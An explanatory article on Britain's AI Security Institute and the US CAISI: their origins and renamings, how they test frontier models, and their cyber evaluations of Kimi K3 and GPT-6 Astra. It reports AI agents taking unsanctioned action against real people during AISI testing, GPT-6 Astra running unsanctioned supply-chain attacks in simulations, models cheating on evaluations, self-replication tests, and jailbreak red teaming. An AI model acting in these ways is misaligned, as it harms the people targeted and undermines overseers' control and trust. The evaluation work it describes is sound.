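# AI safety institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States, and proposals for an Asian or UN-linked body

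## What the British and American institutes were set up to do

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain opened the first one in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. Other governments have since copied the idea, and there are proposals for a shared Asian institute or an independent standards body linked to the United Nations.

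Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American institute has had three names in three years. CAISI, short for its second name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the clearest label for it throughout, because both institutes were known as AISI in 2024. Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model, so what they know about unreleased models comes from access that developers choose to give them.

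### Why governments wanted their own testers

Governments need a tester because of how developers make these models. A developer trains a large language model by having it predict enormous quantities of text and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the predictions improve. Nobody writes the model's abilities into it one by one, so nobody has a full list of them when training ends, and the developer has to discover them by testing. So in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a handful of companies knew roughly what the newest models could do, and officials knew only what those companies chose to tell them. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes company briefings as the norm until November 2023.

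A company's briefing on its own model is poor evidence, because the company has spent heavily on the model and wants to sell it. Even an honest company may not know what to look for, because judging whether a chatbot's advice would really help someone make a nerve agent takes people who know how weapons programmes fail, and much of that knowledge is secret. The AI Security Institute argues for testing by the state because state evaluators can bring national security expertise to a test. Microsoft, a large developer, agrees. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), it writes that testing for such risks has to be a joint effort, since the institutes and the agencies around them hold expertise that nobody else has.

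The models in question are frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The British definition, which Mohanty and Bharadwaj quote, covers models that "can match or exceed the capabilities of current advanced models", so a frontier model of 2023 would not qualify now. Before the summit at which AISI began, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* grouped the dangers under misuse, loss of control and societal harms. Misuse is a person using a model to do damage, such as by writing malicious software. Loss of control is a model acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Societal harms is the least precise of the three categories and has since lost the most priority.

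Pre-deployment testing is testing by outsiders before a developer releases a model, while the developer can still hold it back or strengthen its safeguards. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and account checks that stop a model from helping with harm. Testers want to know how dangerous the model would be without safeguards and how hard the safeguards are to bypass. Testing a model without safeguards takes unusual cooperation from the developer. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, said in a May 2026 statement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that developers frequently supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none.

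Mistakes are harder to correct in open-weight models, because the developer publishes the trained parameters, anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall them. Users can also train the models further, which may remove protections. In an October 2026 study reported in *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that it might not survive further training.

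The AI Security Institute found that on cyber tasks, the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. If that pattern holds, within a year of testers finding a hacking ability in a closed model, anyone will be able to download a free model with the same ability, whatever safeguards the first developer built. Testing closed models therefore also gives governments some warning of what open models will soon be able to do.

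Testing, regulation and standard-setting are different roles, though some institutions combine them. A tester measures what a model does and reports the result to the developer, to ministers or to the public. A regulator can demand documents, set conditions and punish. A standards body writes technical standards, which are agreed specifications for building, testing or reporting something. These are binding only when a law or contract makes them so. The European Union's AI Office acts as the EU's safety institute but, as Mohanty and Bharadwaj note, it also has legal powers under the EU's AI Act. The American institute tests models from inside a standards agency. AISI comes closest to being only a tester.

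### Britain: from taskforce to security institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce. Two months later it gave the chair to Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just published a newspaper essay against the race to build more powerful AI. By September the group was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and was recruiting AI researchers into the civil service.

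Sunak also called an international summit for 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. The government pressed the leading developers to publish their safety policies beforehand, reasoning that openness would build public trust. techUK (2024), the British technology trade association, recorded that several AI companies committed at the summit to government evaluations of their models. This was more useful to testers than the published policies, but the commitment was not backed by law and still is not.

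Sunak launched AISI at Bletchley as the taskforce's permanent successor. The taskforce had published two progress reports, so the institute titled its first, in February 2024, "Third progress report". Since October 2023 it had taken on 23 researchers and begun pre-deployment testing.

The government set up the new body to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies and academics. It said from the start that AISI would not be a regulator. The AI Security Institute's website now gives a longer description of much the same job, which is to give governments a sound scientific understanding of the dangers of advanced AI. Its work includes evaluating risks to national security and public safety, and researching better safeguards, alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and control (limiting the damage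 a model could do if alignment fails). AISI also advises policymakers, works with developers and shares findings with allied governments.

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with no founding statute and no board between it and the minister. This position lets it work with the rest of government from the inside, as it has with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to report flaws in AI safeguards, but it also means that a minister can change AISI's direction by announcing the change in a speech.

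Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, three days after Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the closing declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The change added crime to the institute's agenda, with a new team working alongside the Home Office, the interior ministry, on matters such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The 2023 plans had included bias under societal impacts.

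Judging by what AISI has published, its work changed less than the new name implies, and the main subject it dropped was bias. Its tests of May 2024, nine months before the speech, already covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and the strength of safeguards. The work on crime is new. The AI Security Institute has since published a method for measuring how far text models assist fraud, and an account of its work against AI-generated abuse images. It has also continued research that has little to do with security in the ordinary sense, including studies of whether chatbots misinform voters, why models flatter their users, and whether they admit to being machines when asked. In February 2026 it announced 60 grants for alignment research.

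The latest addition is work on standards. On 22 September 2026 the prime minister committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. Three weeks later the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), in which it offered to help developers settle on good practice that might later inform formal technical standards. AISI added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

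Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the UK's AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models, and that only legislation could change this. Its access depends on the goodwill of the developers and also of the White House, as a 17-day interruption in autumn 2026 showed.

### The United States: one institute, three names

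The American institute goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order assigned a list of tasks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Two days later, as the Bletchley summit opened, the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to carry them out. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (2024), by the think tank IAPS, traces the tasks to sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11 of the order, which dealt with guidelines for safe and secure AI, synthetic content such as fabricated video, and American leadership abroad, including on technical standards.

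NIST is a measurement laboratory within the Department of Commerce, which suited it to the work but limited what the institute could require. Companies follow NIST's guidance on subjects such as cybersecurity mostly by choice, and it cannot punish those that don't. The order instructed the Commerce Department to make developers of the very largest models report on their training runs and safety tests, but the institute had no such power itself and had to negotiate for access.

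In April 2024, the American institute agreed to test models jointly with the British AISI. In August, it signed its first agreements with AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which allowed it to test their major new models before and after release. The two institutes published two joint pre-deployment evaluations that year, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

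President Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new administration. This ended the reporting duty, but the institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it and NIST's general authority to work on AI comes from an act of Congress. Its future was still in doubt for months. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported at the end of May that the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, and had been absent from the Paris summit. On 3 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced a different name without "Safety" in it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

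Lutnick's statement opened with a complaint about "censorship and regulations", according to CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The accompanying instructions said CAISI was to be industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. SSTI, a non-profit that follows American science policy, reproduced the Commerce Department's list of tasks, which begins with guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and goes on to include voluntary agreements with developers.

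Much of the work given to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carried over from the US AI Safety Institute, and some of the institute's supporters saw it that way. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, carried a statement welcoming the continuation of the institute's core mission. That statement fairly describes the testing but omits CAISI's new geopolitical duties. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* summarised these at the time as assessing the state of international AI competition and the adoption of foreign AI systems.

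The centre also has to look for back doors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models. According to its current page, it must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This contrasts sharply with its earlier diplomacy. In November 2024 the Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes, in San Francisco.

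CAISI expanded its testing again on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The government technology publication MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities. According to NIST, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes.

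Microsoft signed with AISI on the same day. It is to work with CAISI on methods of adversarial assessment, which means probing a system for unexpected behaviour, routes to misuse and ways it can fail. The British agreement covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and also research on how conversational AI affects users in sensitive contexts, which has no equivalent in CAISI's list of tasks.

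The group of outside organisations that had formed around the institute kept the word "safety" in its name until the same month. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reported that the AI Safety Institute Consortium was now the NIST AI Consortium, with a brief that included promoting American AI technology.

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the government's preferred term in official documents would be "Super Intelligence", or SI. The term covers AI of every kind, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability.

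CAISI accordingly became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is also the title of the centre's page on NIST's website. That page doesn't date the change, but it almost certainly came between the order and 12 October, when AISI used the new name in a post. NIST's general page on AI had the title *Super intelligence* by the afternoon of 30 September.

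The tasks have barely changed since June 2025, except that "SI" has replaced "AI" in the wording. The administration has not become more favorable to regulation since then. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". CAISI still gets its access through voluntary agreements.

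### The two institutes in December 2026

CAISI's stated remit covers a narrower range of risks than AISI's. NIST directs it to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which seems to largely exclude loss of control, a risk AISI studies at length. CAISI's work has gone somewhat beyond this remit. It has written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, and NIST's list of its autumn releases includes guidance on preparing for incidents while developers are still training and evaluating a model.

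The two differ more in what they publish. AISI was cautious at first. In February 2024 techUK reported that the institute would not publish detailed results and methods, for fear that someone might manipulate the tests. Two months later AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use. It now regularly posts findings on named American models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In 2026 it also published a report on an incident in its own testing, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

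CAISI has published less than AISI, with public reports on only a handful of its 40-odd evaluations. The model assessments on NIST's list since June 2025 concern Chinese systems: several from DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Kimi K3, which CAISI tested jointly with AISI. This is probably because of the terms on which American companies grant it access, and because some of the work takes place in classified settings. Outsiders who want a government's findings on an American model will usually have to read the British ones.

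CAISI offers guidance more readily. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, dated 24 November 2026, invites comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra help that a model gives a person attempting a task.

| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI; develop and test remedies | Act as industry's main contact in government for testing; assess American and foreign systems; help industry write voluntary standards; resist foreign regulation of American technology |
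| **Parent body** | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, within the Department of Commerce |
| **Legal powers** | No power to compel access to a model | Access through voluntary agreements |
| **Risks covered** | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, crime, loss of control, weak safeguards, influence on users | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons; back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems |
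| **Publication practice** | Findings on named American and Chinese models, research papers, open-source testing tools, a report on its own incident | Draft guidance for public comment; since June 2025, assessments of Chinese models; few public results on American ones |

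## How an institute tests a frontier model

Neither AISI nor CAISI can demand access to a model, so an evaluation begins with a negotiation. Testers then choose which harm to test for, build tasks that approximate it, try to get the model's best performance on those tasks, and interpret the scores. The findings may never be made public. AISI has described its method most fully for its cyber tests.

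### Access, and what to look for

The developer and the institute first agree on which version of the model the testers get, for how long, and what they may tell others afterwards. The version matters because testers who have only the public one, with its safeguards on, can't easily tell whether the model is unable to do something or is refusing to. In October 2024, AISI drew up lessons from its early testing, and the LessWrong post *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reproduces the passage on access. In it, AISI asked for a "helpful only" version, one without the training to refuse, alongside the finished product. Testers can then measure what the model can do on the first and how well its safeguards work on the second. Filters outside the model are simpler because a developer can switch them off for a tester without retraining anything.

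Time is harder to get. Outside evaluators have had no access before some releases and less than a week of access before others, though they have occasionally had more than 20 working days. A longer period lets testers write tasks for the particular model, find broken tasks and run them again. It also ties up the developer's staff and may delay the launch. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of the OpenAI model from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model within about a week of those tests, which left little time to change anything.

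An institute that tests a model before release may be testing an unfinished version. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in development) solved one of the institute's simulated attacks in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI's estimate of what the best models could do rose without a new model being released. A reassuring result on an early checkpoint may therefore not hold for the version that customers get.

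The developer wants to keep its designs, its unreleased products and the model's parameters secret. The government wants to keep the tests secret too, because a good test of whether a model could help with a weapon contains much of what a weapon-maker would like to know. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, came out of workshops on the risks of each type of access to closed models and ways to reduce them.

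Testers then choose a risk and write a threat model, which describes who might do the harm, what they already have, which steps they must complete and where an AI model could help. AISI's founding plan of February 2024, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, started from the risks the government set out for the Bletchley summit and focused pre-deployment testing on the areas where AISI could contribute most.

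The threat model determines what counts as a bad result. If the testers are worried about beginners, a model that corrects a beginner's mistakes is already a problem. A skilled criminal group doesn't need that help, so the testers would have to find out whether the model saves experts time or can carry out the whole attack on its own. Each of these abilities needs a different test, and a model can do badly on one and well on another.

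### The kinds of test

The cheapest test is a set of questions with an answer key. Specialists write the questions, the model answers them and software marks the answers. Anyone with the questions can repeat the test, and different models' scores are easy to compare. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a person could act on its answers, since many laboratory failures come from poor manual technique. Question sets also become less useful over time, because a developer may train its next model on text that includes the published questions, and the model can then recall answers it could not have worked out. One remedy is to keep the questions private. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

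AISI tests cyber skills with short practical problems as well as questions. Many are "capture the flag" exercises, a format from hacking competitions in which the solver must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Marking is simple because the model either finds the string or doesn't. AISI sorts these tasks by the experience a person would need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put models' average success rate on apprentice-level tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Before April 2025, no model could complete any expert-level tasks. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

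Short tasks test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a member of the institute's staff listed other weaknesses of short tasks, including their lack of realism and the near absence of defenders watching the network.

In longer agent tasks, the tester gives the model a goal, a computer with tools such as a command line or a browser, and permission to keep going until it finishes or runs out of budget. RepliBench, a suite of such tasks from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that the five best models did well at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. Testing each skill separately can give early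 warning, since testers can see the skills improve before any model can complete the whole process. But the settings are simplified, and a model that passes every test separately may still fail to combine the skills.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network used to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections and an attack path of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Because the steps come in sequence, testers can record how far a model got even if it didn't finish. Ranges are the institutes' most realistic test of an attack, but they are expensive to build, so the institutes have few of them. The strength of a range's defences also depends on how well its builders designed them.

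None of these tests involves a person, but the risk of biological and chemical misuse depends mostly on how much a model helps the person using it. Researchers can measure this help, called uplift, with a controlled trial similar to a drug trial. They recruit people without specialist training, assign them at random to two groups and give both the same task, a safe substitute for a stage of the dangerous one. One group can use the internet, and the other can use both the internet and the model. Experts then mark the work without knowing which group produced it, and the difference between the groups' results is the uplift. AISI planned such studies from the beginning to estimate what it called a model's "counterfactual impact", meaning how much worse a bad actor would do without the model.

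These trials are slow and need many participants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 40 novices (25%) succeed with the internet alone, and 18 of another 40 (45%) succeed with both the internet and the model. The 95% margin on that 20-point difference is also about 20 points, so the model may have raised success by anywhere from almost nothing to about 40 points. Four times as many people would halve the margin, but developers often release another model before a trial of that size is over.

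AISI also does red teaming, which techUK describes as experts interacting with a model and trying to break its safeguards. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past the model's refusals, and especially for a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request. Developers run similar tests and tend to report the results as a refusal rate. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

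That is an improvement, but a refusal rate is an average over a fixed list of attempts, and someone who wants help can keep trying. A government red team is more useful for finding out how much skill and time it takes to get past the safeguards. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed two-week attempt shows only that those testers didn't find one in that time. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the Trends Report found that safeguards had improved but that protection still varied considerably between developers and between types of misuse.

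Some newer tests examine how a model behaves when nobody has told it to do harm. On 28 September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software that the target gets from someone else. Such tests bear on loss of control, and they measure a model's tendency to do harm as well as its ability, since a model might be able to carry out an attack but never do it.

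### Elicitation, Inspect and the running of the tests

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. Testers rewrite the prompts, give the model better tools, let it check its work and allow it many attempts. If they do this badly, the model looks safer than it is. A success proves that the model can do the task, but after a failure, a determined user may still find a combination of prompt, tools and number of attempts that works.

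The budget for each attempt has become more important as agents have improved. Testers usually measure it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute ran its older comparisons with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and for models since August 2025 it has also used up to 50 million on the harder problems. A fixed limit keeps comparisons between models fair, but it can hide what a model would do for someone willing to pay for more tokens. The institute argued, in a post whose title begins "More compute, more capability", that tests of agents need to account for the computing power a model uses while it works.

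Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, builds each test from three parts. The dataset holds the problems and, usually, the right answers. The solver sets how the model works on each problem, including the prompts, the tools and the number of turns it may take. The scorer marks the result.

A harmless example is a test of whether models can find mistakes in spreadsheets. The dataset would be 50 spreadsheets, each with a note of the faulty cell. The solver would give the model a file, let it run calculations and stop it after 20 turns, and the scorer would compare the cell the model chose with the one in the note. To test another model, the tester changes only the model's name. Inspect can run the model's commands inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and it logs what the model wrote and did. When an answer is too long or varied for an automatic match, a second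 language model can mark it against written criteria. This is quick, but the marker makes mistakes, so careful testers check a sample by hand.

The AI Security Institute presented the release of Inspect as a way to coordinate across borders and institutions. Sharing the software does seem to help with this, because two institutes that get different scores for the same model can compare their set-ups line by line. But it doesn't give either institute the other's private tasks, which are often the valuable part of an evaluation.

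Testing takes a lot of computing time because a model's responses vary from run to run, so testers have to repeat each task. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, a tool that continues testing where the results are still uncertain and stops where they have settled. Containment has also become a larger part of the job. On 1 October 2026, AISI described new security for its test environments, after the incident that summer in which its agents had acted outside them.

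After a test, someone has to read the logs to see why the model passed or failed. A model may fail because a tool broke or because it refused the task, and neither failure is much evidence about its ability. It may also pass by cheating, and AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Comparing, reporting and publishing

A score alone means little to a minister, so AISI compares models with people in two ways. It grades tasks by the experience they require, with "practitioner" meaning a task for someone with three to ten years in cybersecurity. For longer tests, it estimates how many hours an expert would take. Both are useful shorthand, but they describe the task, not the model. A model that solves a cyber range that would take an expert 20 hours does not necessarily match the expert at everything the expert does in that time.

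Institutes also compare a model with earlier ones, which requires keeping the test conditions the same. AISI has 96 narrow cyber tasks in its current suite but uses a subset of 70 for comparisons over time.

Developers are among the main readers of the results. AISI uses its findings to help companies strengthen their safeguards, and companies also consider the results when making release decisions, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI cannot stop a release, so a bad result leads to changes only if the developer agrees to make them or ministers take up the matter.

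The last step is publication, which is often partial. The AI Security Institute says it can't release everything because the results often contain sensitive material. Readers outside government typically get the scores, an outline of the method and some of the caveats, but not the tasks, so they can't check whether the tasks measure what the institute thinks they measure.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

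The Beijing company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and announced that it would publish the parameters by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their joint report, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July, so they had at most a week with the released model. They examined the threat of an attacker using the model for hacking. They reported that they could run only a selection of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

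The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 41 tasks is built on a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model is given the flaw and has to turn it into a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The benchmark has a series of milestones, the highest of which is full control of the target.

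Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% and GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, scored 24.4%. According to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), the institutes did not name the American models. Kimi K3 reached the top level on none of the 41 tasks, while the American models reached it on an average of 20. The benchmark must therefore give credit for lower levels, so Kimi K3's score doesn't mean that it produced a finished exploit a third of the time.

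Chance can shift a model's score, especially when a test has few tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 32.2% of 100 independent tasks. The standard error is √(0.322 × 0.678 ÷ 100), or about 4.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 9 points either way, so the model's true success rate plausibly lies between 23% and 41%. With 41 tasks, the same formula gives a margin of about 14 points.

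That formula doesn't fit ExploitBench exactly. Partial credit makes scores vary less than plain passes and fails do, which narrows the margin of error. But all 41 tasks concern one piece of software, V8, so a model that happens to be good or bad with it will be so throughout, which makes the score a less reliable measure of exploit-writing in general. Neither adjustment comes close to explaining the 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the American models. Kimi K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 is much less certain on this benchmark alone, even though both models faced the same tasks.

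The second test was The Last Ones, with ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. These results give some independent support for ranking Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 also completed the attack once. Four closed models had done that before, and the best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts.

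An attacker can keep trying, so even a model that usually fails may eventually succeed. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This too is an illustration, because Kimi K3's true success rate is unknown. Its one success in ten attempts is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, which would put the chance of at least one success in another ten attempts anywhere from 2 or 3% to almost 100%. Attempts on a real network also wouldn't be independent, since a clumsy failure may alert the people who run it.

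UK AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 on a common scale with other models using a method inspired by item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, based on which models solved which tasks. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance. The institutes gave Kimi K3's position a wider margin of error because it came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' positions came from many more tasks in several areas of hacking.

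The American models ran with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide their ability, while Kimi K3 ran with whatever protections it had. Those protections probably did little to hide Kimi K3's ability, because they did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in any of the tests.

The models differed less in what they would do for a would-be hacker than the gap between 32.2% and 76.2% suggests, because an ordinary customer of an American company gets a model with the safeguards on, while a customer of Moonshot got something close to what the institutes tested. Moonshot has since published the parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model without Moonshot's involvement.

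UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary and based on a small set of benchmarks. They also noted that The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real company because it has no active defenders or defensive software, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the builders put in a path for it to find. They concluded only that Kimi K3 could, when directed and given a foothold inside the network, attack small and weakly defended systems on its own.

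In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model scored 100% on ExploitBench. The benchmark can still rank weaker models, as it did for Kimi K3, but it can no longer show how far ahead the leading ones are.

### How far open-weight models trail

The Kimi K3 results covered one model at one point in time. AISI published a broader measurement the same month, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI takes an open-weight model, finds the closed model that performs about as well on the same tests, and counts the months between their release dates.

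AISI used 70 narrow tasks: 18 for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task, using up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also ran the models on its cyber ranges, including ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each on The Last Ones.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
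|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10, is based on GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the longer attack. The spread in the estimate reflects the difference between the results of two kinds of test, narrow tasks and cyber ranges, and isn't a margin of error. AISI treats the longer lag on the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. When a model stalls halfway through a range, testers also can't always tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing over a long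 task.

AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. Refusals were hardly an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by retrying a few times.

The open models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a full 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts can make up for some lack of skill, as the arithmetic for Kimi K3 showed, but they don't help with a step that the model can't do at all.

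The gap may not stay this small. The closed models in the comparison date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its figures don't predict whether open models will match them as quickly. The open model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in July, only three months after AISI had reported the first completion by any model. But on average it got little more than halfway, so comparing only first completions would make open models look closer to the frontier than they were.

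### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI needed a harder test. It spent five months building a range called Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The network separates its corporate, management and research parts and follows many of the practices that security advisers recommend. The builders did not deliberately include a way through. The model had to gain administrative control of the research part and received no hints about how.

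AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. With their cyber safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, Constantin reported. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
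| Completed runs solved | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Median time per solve | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost per solve | $168 | $429 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of a high success rate, but they are compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%, again treating the runs as independent. The count for GPT-6 Astra also excludes unfinished runs, so it slightly overstates the model's performance if those runs were going badly. Neither point matters much, because the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is so large.

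AISI was struck by the models' methods as well as their scores. According to its technical report, quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, perhaps partly because a range with a planted route gives a model less reason to do research. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's judgement that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote on X that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

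The technical report lists many caveats. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no human or AI team was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had turned off a built-in Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no real users, no old equipment and no cloud services, which most real organisations now depend on. Not all of these differences made the network easier to attack, because careless staff and forgotten machines usually help attackers.

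The most awkward caveat is that AISI misconfigured a router in the range, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. This makes Zero Energy a poorer test of a complete attack than AISI intended, because the runs don't show that the models could have got through the outer layer. But the models still had to defeat the hardened systems inside. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and never defeated them, so the error doesn't explain why the two newer models succeeded.

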